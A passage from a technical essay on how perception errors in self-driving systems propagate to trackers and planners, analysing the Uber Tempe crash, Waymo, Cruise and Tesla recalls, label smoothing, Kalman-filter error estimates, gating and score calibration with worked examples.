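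| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible. The SUV was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The software repeatedly discarded her earlier positions, which caused much of the failure. A pedestrian's movement from one picture to the next is hard to distinguish from measurement error, but at an ordinary walking pace she would have covered about 5 metres between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact. Several seconds of positions would have shown her crossing steadily.

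A steady label would not have been enough, however. Between 3.9 and 1.5 seconds before impact, whenever the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough for a prediction, the software predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles there. She was walking across that lane towards the SUV's. The software predicted a path in the SUV's lane only at 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was already entering it.

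The Tempe crash was only partly an interface failure, because the classifier also mislabeled the pedestrian, which is an ordinary model error. But the sensors detected her for more than five seconds, and code that relied more on her earlier positions could have tolerated a wrong label. The situation was also foreseeable, since Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

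### How much room there was to stop

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the SUV was 243 feet (74 metres) from where it hit her, travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20.0 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². At that rate,

stopping distance = v² / (2a) = 20.0² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

This leaves out Uber's limit on *jerk*, the rate at which braking builds up. At the permitted 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the stopping distance rises to about 42 metres. That still left 32 metres to spare, or 1.6 seconds at full speed. The last moment to begin a full stop within Uber's limits was therefore about 2.3 seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

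By 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained, and stopping in time would have required harder braking than the limits allowed. The software classed this as an emergency and began what Uber called *action suppression*. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

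If the software could still prevent a collision within its limits, it then braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually, because it did not brake hard just to soften an impact.

A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, within both limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35, because the jerk limit would have made the braking build up too slowly. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the SUV would have hit her at about 23 mph.

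### The official cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

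The NTSB also named contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators ineffectively, and did too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. The relabelling does not appear in the statement of cause, though the NTSB criticises Uber in a separate finding for not managing the risk that its software would misclassify a pedestrian and mispredict her path. Putting the operator first makes sense for a test vehicle that relied on a person to catch its errors, but a driverless car would have had no such person.

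The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

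When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had made several changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked in an emergency even if it could only soften the impact.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, with Uber's radars moved to another frequency.

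Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Since Uber had improved the classifier as well as the rules, the result doesn't show whether keeping the earlier positions would have been enough. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

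### A towed pickup and an articulated bus

Code can also mispredict an object whose label never changes, if it assumes too much from the object's shape or heading. Two recalls are examples.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup hung at an angle, partly in the next lane, where a Waymo car coming from behind hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the regulator and covering 444 vehicles, states that the software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed at a persistent angle. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between truck and pickup. A likely explanation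 is that the software expected the pickup to move roughly the way it was pointing, as vehicles normally do, but Waymo did not confirm this and again left the cause field as "not reported". It updated its cars between 20 December and 12 January.

The bus case is clearer. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a company linked to General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives the sequence:

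1. The car saw both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop.
2. The rear section then completely hid the front section.
3. The bus slowed down within a few seconds.
4. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.

The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. No one was injured. The recall covered 300 driving systems. Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January 2023 and fixed it on 25 March, two days after the crash.

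Cruise's software correctly recognised that the bus could bend, but this led it to rely on a prediction about the part of the bus its sensors couldn't detect, even though they detected the rear section slowing down. The error in Tempe was nearly the opposite, because the software there discarded observations it should have used. Keeping an object's history is a good rule only if new observations can override that history.

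Neither recall report mentions a changing label, so more stable labels would probably not have prevented these crashes. The second Waymo collision also shows that when cars run identical software, an object unusual enough to mislead one car will probably mislead the next one that meets it.

### Keeping history and several possible labels

The simplest remedy for Tempe's resets is to store positions and speed separately from the label. When the label changes, the tracker switches to another motion model but starts it from the existing speed. This saves time, because in Tempe the software needed between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds after some relabellings before it predicted any movement. However, a label sometimes changes because the tracker has mistakenly attached a different object's detections to the track, and keeping the history then mixes data from two objects. A tracker can reduce this risk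 by checking whether the new position is physically reachable from the old one.

A more thorough remedy is to keep several possible labels at once, each with a weight. When a new position arrives, the code multiplies each weight by how well that label's motion model predicted the position, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose "bicycle" has a weight of 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.4, and the new position fits a pedestrian's movement three times as well as a bicycle's. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the new weights are 0.33 and 0.67. The code now favors "pedestrian", even if the classifier still outputs "bicycle".

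Working trackers already do something like this. The documentation for the Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker*, part of an open-source driving system, describes running pedestrian and bicycle models at the same time so that an object can switch between them. The tracker also has separate models for cars and large vehicles, which are hard to tell apart. *SDVTracker*, another tracker for self-driving vehicles, runs several motion models together and combines their predictions according to its confidence in each.

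Averaging predictions is reasonable over a tenth of a second, when they differ by centimetres, but it can be dangerous over three seconds. In the example at the start of this section, one prediction puts a bicycle 15 metres up the lane and the other puts a pedestrian 4.2 metres to the side. Their average is a point where neither is likely to be. A planner should receive both paths with their weights, and brake if the more dangerous one is likely enough.

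Ivanovic and colleagues tested a related approach, in which a forecasting network receives all the class probabilities instead of only the top label. On 1,637 recorded scenes from Tokyo, this modestly reduced the average position error over three seconds, from 0.69 to 0.65 metres. The forecasts also assigned significantly more probability to the paths that objects really took. On Lyft's data, the full probabilities made almost no difference. Lyft's classifier gave nearly every object probabilities close to 0 or 1, even when the object's label later changed, so they added little information to the top label.

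The team also tried a network with a separate output for each class and weighted the outputs by the class probabilities. On the Tokyo data, its error was 0.84 metres, worse than using the top label alone. The researchers think training all the outputs together made them compete to fit the same path. Carrying several labels can therefore help, but the benefit depends heavily on how the software combines them.

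### Votes and separate thresholds

Other remedies make the label itself change less often. *COVTrack++* (2026) describes how, with a single high score threshold, a slight change in an object's appearance can make it pass in one picture and fail in the next, so the tracker breaks its path into pieces.

Using a higher threshold to switch a label on than to switch it off, known as *hysteresis*, stops much of this. Here is an invented series of pedestrian scores, with one threshold at 0.5 and then with thresholds of 0.6 for on and 0.4 for off:

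| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| One threshold | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | off |
| Two thresholds | off | off | off | on | on | on | on | off |

The number of changes falls from six to two, but the label switches on at picture 4 instead of picture 2, a delay of 0.2 seconds at ten pictures a second. Taking a majority vote over recent pictures causes a similar delay.

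Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested voting and locking on a system that reads traffic signs in night-time video from Indian roads. The system remembers the last five labels for each sign. It locks a label that appears at least three times with high enough average confidence, and replaces it only if another label appears three times with clearly higher confidence. Without any memory, the system was right 64.75% of the time. Voting alone raised accuracy only to 65.17%, and the label changed between consecutive observations 2.23% of the time. Locking the first confident label without a vote reduced changes to 1.24% but lowered accuracy to 62.64%, because the system also locked in early mistakes. Voting and locking together reduced changes to 0.69% and raised accuracy to 75.33%.

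Stability is a poor goal by itself because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, a system that always gives the same wrong label has no flicker. Their tracking, locking and filtering rules also don't suit every detector. When they added the rules to a rival system, its accuracy fell from 72.90% to 66.98%, partly because the tracker dropped some of that system's low-confidence detections.

One of their rules, that "unknown" can never replace a locked label, would have changed what happened in Tempe, where Uber's software repeatedly replaced "vehicle" with "other". With such a rule, the software might have kept the label "vehicle" from 4.2 seconds before impact onwards. It would then have steadily but wrongly predicted that the woman would move up the left lane as a vehicle would.

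Two more tests give mixed support. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) found that linking detections over time raised a combined accuracy score by up to 5% in animal videos, where a rabbit had briefly been labelled a swan and a cat. *WASABI* (2026), a system that stabilises lane maps, reduced flicker in the labels of lane boundaries by 30.2%, from 0.0389 to 0.0271. Most of that improvement came from cleaning up each picture's output, since flicker rose only to 0.0278 with all tracking over time switched off, including a vote over ten pictures. Tracking also slightly lowered the detection score, from 0.422 to 0.412, because the system withholds a new lane until it has matched it three times in a row.

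Short votes may help road users even less. When Ivanovic and colleagues applied a half-second majority vote to Lyft's data, it corrected only 1% to 3% of the label changes, because most wrong labels lasted longer than the vote. In Tempe, the label "other" lasted one second, from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact. Removing it by majority vote would have required about two seconds of pictures.

The table compares the delays for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Each delay runs from the first picture with a new label until the code acts on that label, assuming every later picture has the same label.

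| Remedy | Added delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Keep history when the label changes | None | 0 m |
| Carry several labels with weights | None, though the weights may take several pictures to shift | 0 m |
| Two thresholds, as in the example | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Three of the last five, ten pictures a second | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Three of the last five, five pictures a second | 0.4 s | 8 m |
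| Six of the last ten, ten pictures a second | 0.5 s | 10 m |

On real roads, Mishra and colleagues' system checked for signs about five times a second. At their top speed of 71 km/h, it had enough time to lock a label for signs that stayed in view for two or three seconds, but not for some that were visible for less time.

Designers can choose whether to delay switching a label on or switching it off. If missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing, the label "pedestrian" should switch on at the low threshold that the cost formula gives, say 0.1, and switch off only when the score has stayed below 0.05 for several pictures. The car then reacts immediately to a possible pedestrian but keeps the label for longer, so each false alarm makes it brake for longer.

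## Error estimates passed to sensor fusion

A planner needs to know where an object is as well as what it is. In the simplified car, the detector sends the tracker an error estimate with each position. If the car also has radar, the tracker combines the positions from both sensors, a process called *sensor fusion*. It gives more weight to positions with smaller error estimates, so a wrong estimate can make the combined position inaccurate even when the detector's position is reasonable.

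### Weighting each reading by its error

Engineers usually state an error as a standard deviation σ, in metres. Its square, σ², is the *variance*. If two sensors have independent, bell-shaped errors that average zero, the best weight for each reading z is one divided by its variance, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive:

fused position = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

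fused variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a camera network reports a vehicle 50 metres ahead with a stated error of 0.5 metres, but its true error is 2 metres. Radar reports the same vehicle at 46 metres with a stated error of 1 metre, which is accurate.

| | Camera error stated as 0.5 m | Camera error stated as 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of camera and radar | 80% and 20% | 20% and 80% |
| Fused distance | 49.2 m | 46.8 m |
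| Error according to the formula | 0.45 m | 0.89 m |
| Actual error | 1.61 m | 0.89 m |

The actual error in the first column is √(0.8² × 2² + 0.2² × 1²) = 1.61 metres. The radar alone would have had an error of 1 metre, so adding the camera made the position estimate worse even though the stated error fell by half.

Overstating an error does less harm. If the camera's true error were 0.5 metres and it reported 2, the fused position would have an actual error of 0.81 metres and a stated error of 0.89. The actual error is worse than the 0.45 metres an accurate report would have given, but the planner would still leave enough room.

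A tracker usually processes readings as they arrive. The *Kalman filter* does this by keeping an estimate x with variance P. When a reading z with variance R comes in, it computes

K = P / (P + R)

new x = x + K × (z − x)

new P = (1 − K) × P

If the filter holds the camera's estimate of 50 metres with P = 0.25, and the radar reads 46 metres with R = 1, then K = 0.2. The new estimate is 50 + 0.2 × (46 − 50) = 49.2 metres and the new P is 0.2, the same answer as before. Between readings, the filter updates x using the object's estimated speed and increases P to allow for motion it can't predict.

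A Kalman filter doesn't use the measurement z when it updates its error covariance P. The stated error therefore shrinks by the same amount whether the two sensors agree to the centimetre or differ by 4 metres, so the filter can't correct a false error estimate by itself.

### The gate that discards outliers

Before using a reading, a tracker normally checks that it is plausible. This check, called a *gate*, divides the squared difference by the variance it should have:

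d² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

If the error estimates are right, d² exceeds 6.63 for only 1% of genuine readings, so 6.63 is a common threshold. In the example, the squared difference is 16. With the camera's false error estimate, d² is 16 / 1.25 = 12.8, so the tracker rejects the good radar reading. With the true error estimate, d² would be 16 / 5 = 3.2, and the tracker would accept it.

The stated variance of the difference is a quarter of the real one, so the gate would reject about 20% of genuine radar readings instead of 1%. The result also depends on which reading arrives first. If the radar reading had come first, the same gate would have rejected the camera's reading, and the tracker would have ended up closer to the truth by luck.

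A rejected reading can cause a second error. In the mapping method that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the code treats a measurement that falls outside every gate as a new landmark. A vehicle tracker with the same rule would report one vehicle to the planner as two, 4 metres apart.

The threshold can also be misread, because packages define it differently. *FusionCore* (2026), an open-source filter for robots, compares d² with a separate threshold for each sensor. Its threshold for a three-dimensional GPS position is 16.27, which should pass 99.9% of genuine readings. An older package, robot_localization, compares its threshold with d, the square root. If a programmer copied 16.27 into robot_localization, it would accept GPS readings up to about 16 standard deviations from the filter's prediction. Copying the equivalent robot_localization value, 4.03, into FusionCore would make it reject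 about a quarter of genuine readings.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S that was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The car went under the trailer without braking, and its driver died.

Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The car also had radar, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the radar "tunes out" anything that looks like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. Radar of that period measured closing speed well but height poorly. A trailer crossing at a right angle has almost no speed along the car's path, so its radar returns resemble those of a sign or bridge.

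The NTSB attributed the collision to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, caused by overreliance on automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers disengage for long periods. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, found no defect and noted that automatic braking systems of the time were designed for rear-end collisions, not crossing traffic.

Here the camera system reported no obstacle, rather than a wrong distance with too small an error as in the worked example. A missing detection has no error estimate to put into the formula, so the programmers needed a separate rule for radar returns that the camera didn't confirm. Every such rule trades missed obstacles against false braking.

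Tesla changed that rule in September 2016, when it announced software that could brake on radar alone. In 2021 it began building cars without radar. Musk argued that when radar and vision disagree, it is better to rely on vision because it is more precise. Under the weighting formula, greater precision justifies giving the camera more weight but not dropping the radar, since an extra independent reading always reduces the error if its stated variance is right. Musk's argument is stronger if nobody can state the radar's errors accurately, as with returns that might come from either a bridge or a trailer.

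### Shared errors and late readings

The formula also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose seven cameras watch the same pedestrian, and each has its own error of 1 metre. They also share an error of 1 metre because the same faulty survey fixed all their positions. Each camera's total variance is 1 + 1 = 2. A program that treats the cameras as independent counts the shared error as seven separate errors and computes a fused variance of 2/7, an error of 0.53 metres. But averaging reduces only the separate errors, so the real variance is 1/7 + 1, an error of 1.07 metres.

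*CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) avoids this in a system that tracks pedestrians with several cameras. Its code splits each error estimate into a shared part and a separate part, fuses the separate parts, and adds the shared part once at the end. This works only if the programmer knows which errors are shared.

Double counting also happens when trackers exchange results. If one tracker sends its estimate to another and later receives it back as part of a combined estimate, it may treat its own old data as new evidence. For such cases, Gammelli and colleagues recommend *covariance intersection*, a cautious method that remains valid when the relationship between the errors is unknown. It loses some accuracy when the estimates are in fact independent. When it combines two estimates of a single distance, the result can be no more precise than the better of the two.

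A late timestamp produces an error that averaging can't remove. Suppose a car is closing on a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second, and the camera software needs 0.2 seconds to process a picture. If the software stamps the result with the time processing finished, the reported distance is 4 metres too long. That would account for the entire disagreement in the worked example. At a parking speed of 2 metres per second, the error is only 40 centimetres, so a test in a car park could easily miss it.

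The usual remedy for late readings is to record when the sensor took each one and, when a late reading arrives, have the filter recompute its estimates from that time onward. A filter can also estimate a constant sensor bias along with the position, but it needs another sensor without that bias for comparison.

### Testing whether the stated errors are right

Engineers can test a filter with the same d² that the gate uses. If the stated errors are right, d² for a single distance should average 1. Over 50 independent readings, the average should fall between about 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of tests. In the worked example, the average would be about 4, which clearly fails the test.

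The test must include the readings that the gate rejected. Averaging only the accepted readings leaves out the largest values, which lowers the average in the example from 4 to about 1.8. The test can't identify which sensor has the wrong error estimate, and it misses any error that both sensors share, because that error cancels out of the difference between their readings.

If the true positions are known, engineers can directly compare each sensor's actual errors with its stated errors. They can also check *coverage*, the share of true positions that fall inside the stated error region. For a position on the ground, the region within two standard deviations should contain 86.5% of the true positions.

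One check isn't enough, as results from Roberts and colleagues show. One of their methods had a coverage of 85.9% in degraded pictures, which is almost exactly right, but its mean squared error was 2.7 times the stated value because some of the remaining errors were very large. Averages over all detections can also mislead. For a different method, the mean d² was about 31 among the fifth of detections with the lowest confidence scores, while the correct average for a two-dimensional position is 2.

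### Fixed, hand-tuned and learned error estimates

Many trackers don't use the detector's error estimate. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) notes that its own predecessor and many other trackers assumed the same fixed error for every measurement, although real errors vary between detections. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, states that trackers often perform satisfactorily even when the Kalman filter's assumptions don't hold, with rules of thumb to compensate.

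Another shortcut is to derive the weight from the confidence score, as the tracker *Easy-Poly* (2025) does. But that score estimates whether an object is there, not how far off its measured position is. A detector can give a truck a high confidence score and still get its distance wrong by several metres.

Newer methods train networks to predict the error of each measurement. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) reports that a Kalman filter estimated vehicle paths more accurately with predicted errors for laser scan matching than with a fixed error. Roberts and colleagues compared four kinds of error estimate, using the same detections for each. The table gives the results for seven cameras overlooking a public area, averaged over six kinds of image degradation. Tracking accuracy is 100 minus the total misses, false tracks and identity swaps as a percentage of the people present.

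| Error estimates | Squared error ÷ stated variance (ideal 1) | Accuracy, GM-PHD tracker | Accuracy, JIPDA tracker | Accuracy, δ-GLMB tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned rule based on distance | 0.86 | 74.3 | 65.7 | 57.6 |
| Basic estimate divided by confidence score | 2.73 | 72.3 | 63.9 | 43.7 |
| Hand-tuned rule times one constant | 7.67 | 71.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |
| Learned for each detection | 1.58 | 75.0 | 66.8 | 51.5 |

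The team multiplied the hand-tuned variances by a constant to correct them, but chose the constant after trimming extreme errors from the data. The scaled variances greatly understated the errors that remained, which lowered the JIPDA tracker's accuracy by 1 point and the δ-GLMB tracker's by 18. The harm from a bad error estimate therefore depends heavily on the code that receives it.

Better calibration didn't always improve tracking. In clear pictures, the hand-tuned rule overstated the errors, with a ratio of 0.45, compared with 1.13 for the learned estimates. Yet over five test periods and all three trackers, the hand-tuned rule was 0.4 points more accurate, a difference within the noise. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which overstating an error did little damage.

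The figures in the table come from only 40 moments, or 20 seconds of video, though the learned estimates also beat the hand-tuned rule at keeping track of which object was which in degraded images over the five longer periods. The bad weather was artificial, and the team retrained the detector for each condition, whereas a tracker in real use would face its first snowstorm without that retraining.

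Küppers found an even smaller benefit on driving videos. The best correction to the detector's position error estimates raised tracking accuracy from 36.8 to 37.7, but another lowered it to 34.9. That correction had narrowed the estimates, and Küppers suspects that the tracker then matched fewer detections to existing tracks, as happens with gating when error estimates shrink.

Real errors also often don't follow a bell curve. Küppers found that large position errors were much more common than a bell curve predicts. In *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu and Campbell (2025) report that a car's errors in locating itself from camera images stop following the curve in poor weather and light, and they model these errors with a mixture of several curves instead. With such errors, a gate meant to pass 99% of genuine readings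 may pass fewer, even when the variance is right.

Some recent designs omit the explicit error estimate. In *CRUISE* (2026) and *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), a network weights each sensor's data by learned uncertainty before the system produces any object list. This could reduce the influence of a dirty camera early on. But engineers can't run the d² test on an internal weight, because it isn't an error in metres.

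### From detector scores to the probability that an object exists

A tracker must also decide whether an object is there at all. One detection could be a reflection, so the tracker combines the scores from successive pictures. Küppers derives a rule for this, which in terms of odds is:

new odds = old odds × [s / (1 − s)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Here s is the detector's score and b is the share of its detections that are right. Dividing by the odds of b prevents the tracker from counting the detector's general reliability again with every picture. The full version also allows for objects appearing and disappearing between pictures.

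Suppose b is 0.5, the odds start at 1 to 1, and an object scores 0.7 in five pictures in a row. Each picture multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so they reach 69 to 1, a probability of 0.99. If detections with a score of 0.7 are actually correct only 40% of the time, each picture should have multiplied the odds by 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, giving a probability of 0.12. A calibration error of 0.3 in each picture therefore produces an error of 0.87 in the final probability.

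Leaving out b has a similar effect. If 70% of the detector's outputs are right, a score of 0.7 is average and shouldn't change the odds. Code that ignores b will still raise the probability to 0.99 after five such pictures.

The rule also assumes that each image provides independent evidence. Since a detector's errors tend to persist from one image to the next, the tracker may count the same mistake several times. Calibrating the detector's score on single images doesn't solve this.

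Küppers tested the rule on recorded drives with an overconfident detector. The tracker dropped objects when their probability fell below 0.3, and the test counted only those above 0.5. Calibrating the scores raised tracking accuracy from 36.8 to 47.4. False tracks fell from 3.06 to 1.41 per picture, but missed objects rose from 3.16 to 3.88. The tracker followed 24% of objects for less than a fifth of their time in view, up from 18% before calibration.

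Calibration lowered the scores but the thresholds stayed the same, so more objects were missed. The accuracy measure obscures this because it weighs a miss and a false track equally. Küppers suggests changing the thresholds to recover some of the missed objects, but did not test this.

### How much each design depends on good scores

If one tracker tolerates bad scores and another doesn't, a detector's calibration requirement has to depend on the tracker. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, developed a way to work out that requirement. They estimate how often the whole system does badly at each level of calibration error, and then compute how common each level may be:

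chance of a bad result = sum over levels of (chance of a bad result at that level × share of cases at that level)

For example, suppose a tracker does badly in 5% of cases when the scores are good and 60% when they are poor. To keep bad results to 10% overall, the scores may be poor in at most 9% of cases. If a better tracker does badly in only 20% of the poor cases, that limit rises to 33%. (These numbers are invented.)

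The team applied this to a system, studied with Boeing, that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway before landing. A neural network finds possible vehicles in pictures from the aircraft, and a tracker computes the probability that each one exists. The researchers compared four trackers:

- The baseline ignored scores and started a track when detections arrived in enough of the pictures.
- The "naive" tracker multiplied the odds by s / (1 − s) for each picture, which is the rule above without b.
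- The "regression" tracker took the mean and variance of recent scores and used a fitted linear model to convert them into evidence.
- The "histogram" tracker used the same two numbers but looked up how often they had occurred with real and false objects in earlier data.

Of the three trackers that used scores, the naive tracker was the most sensitive to miscalibration. Its chance of producing an existence probability that was off by more than 0.4 rose the most sharply as the detector's calibration error increased. The other two used past data to convert scores into evidence, which partly recalibrated them.

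In a second test, the team made the pictures brighter or darker and measured the range of brightness over which each tracker stayed within set limits. The table shows the number of misses and false alarms on unaltered pictures, each divided by the number of real objects.

| Tracker | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Brightness range within miss limit | Brightness range within false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
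| Baseline, no scores | 21.7% | 4.8% | 93% | 80% |
| Naive | 28.6% | 3.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Regression | 22.7% | 7.5% | 77% | 56% |
| Histogram | 20.4% | 7.9% | 82% | 17% |

The baseline tolerated the widest range on both measures. The histogram tracker missed slightly fewer objects in unaltered pictures, but had more false alarms. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that altered pictures made the detector lose real objects and report false ones, and that no tracker could fully correct these errors. The naive tracker's 0% looks odd, because its false-alarm rate in unaltered pictures was well below the 11% limit. The method counted a brightness level only if a fitted curve was below the limit with 90% confidence, and the curve was based on just 11 tested levels.

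The second system was a driving program with a forecaster, a planner and a controller. The forecaster predicted another vehicle's path and gave an uncertainty between 0 and 1. One planner kept further from the other vehicle when uncertainty was high, and another focused on staying in lane. The team varied the uncertainty but not the predicted path, using 12,452 examples from recorded driving in Boston and Singapore.

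With the first planner, higher uncertainty made the car's plans safer but lowered their overall driving score, which also covered progress and lane position. The lane-keeping planner generally did best at a medium uncertainty of about 0.5, whether or not the forecast was accurate. For that planner, a perfectly calibrated uncertainty near 0 or 1 could lead to a worse plan than a miscalibrated one near 0.5.

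The results also depended on whether the team computed uncertainty from the spread of the most likely path or from how evenly the forecast was divided among several paths. With the first measure, the avoiding planner had a better overall driving score than a planner that ignored uncertainty. With the second, its score was worse, but it kept a safer distance.

The runway evidence is weaker than the driving evidence. The researchers couldn't vary the scores independently, so they compared tracks that happened to be well or badly calibrated. Badly calibrated tracks may also have been harder to follow for other reasons, such as distance. The data came from only 12 landing scenarios. The researchers defined the "true" probability that a vehicle existed as the share of its appearances that the detector had found, so a real vehicle detected half the time got a probability of 0.5.

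Both studies also left out feedback. The driving test evaluated each plan separately, without having the car carry it out and record the scene from its new position. In a moving car, a cautious plan changes the next image and therefore the next error estimate.

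## Outputs the receiving code was not built to handle

A learned module can produce an *out-of-range output*, which the receiving code cannot process or would misread because of the output's format, unit, size or timing. A wrong score or error estimate does not count, because it is still the kind of number the tracker expects. Somebody usually notices if the code crashes, but code that misreads a value keeps running.

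### What a type check catches

The usual protection is a *type check*, which tests whether a value is of the expected kind, such as a number rather than text. It reliably catches only the first of the seven kinds of out-of-range output in the table.

| Kind of output | Example | Does a type check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable format | "about 31 metres" where the code expects 31 | Yes |
| Not-a-number | The result of dividing zero by zero | No |
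| Physically impossible value | A distance of −3 metres | Only if the type excludes negative numbers |
| Wrong unit or scale | 102, in feet, for 31 metres | Only if the type includes the unit |
| Plausible but absurd value | A car that drives at 25 m/s and reverses a tenth of a second later | No |
| Stale or late value | A correct distance from one second ago | No |
| Default that also has a meaning | A speed of 0 for "no reading" | Only if the code has a separate way to mark a missing value |

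Not-a-number, or NaN, is a value of the same type as ordinary decimal numbers. Any test of whether it is above, below or equal to another number comes out false. The rules "drop the object if the score is below 0.5" and "keep the object if the score is at least 0.5" do the same thing for every ordinary number, but if a detector returns NaN as a score, the first rule keeps the object and the second drops it.

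A single NaN position destroys a Kalman filter's track. A gate that rejects readings when d² exceeds 6.63 accepts it, because d² is also NaN and the comparison is false. The update x + K × (z − x) then gives NaN, and so does every later update, since arithmetic with NaN gives NaN. The filter's error estimate, P, still looks normal because its formula doesn't use the reading.

Scale errors can go unnoticed just as easily. If a new detector reports scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, an existing threshold of 0.5 passes everything above half a percent. A default value can cause widespread harm, as in November 2025, when a fault at the internet company Cloudflare gave all of some customers' traffic a bot score of zero. Programmers can define separate types for metres and feet, or for values that may be missing, but a network outputs bare numbers, and somebody still has to know their units.

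### Tesla's October 2021 recall

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released a software update to drivers who were trying out its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" features. By the next morning, some of them were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla wrote and filed with the regulator, traces the fault through four steps:

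1. Each car has two computer chips, and one of them sleeps while the parked car is in "Sentry Mode" or "Summon Standby Mode".
2. With the new software, the chips could lose communication with each other when the car woke up.
3. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should.
4. When other vehicles were present, this could produce negative object speeds, which could trigger collision warnings and emergency braking.

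Within hours on Sunday, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored older software, or did both. By that evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day and a half after the original release. Tesla decided on Tuesday to classify the correction as a recall.

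The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. The main danger was that a following driver would rear-end a car that braked unnecessarily.

The report doesn't explain how irregular running produced negative speeds. Timing is a likely cause, because the detector that Zhu and colleagues tested also gave parked vehicles false speeds when the interval between pictures was wrong. Tesla also doesn't define "negative" or describe how the braking code used the sign. A negative speed isn't necessarily an error. It could describe a reversing car if the software measures speed along the road, or an approaching car if it measures speed relative to the driver's own car. A check that rejected all negative speeds could therefore have hidden real hazards.

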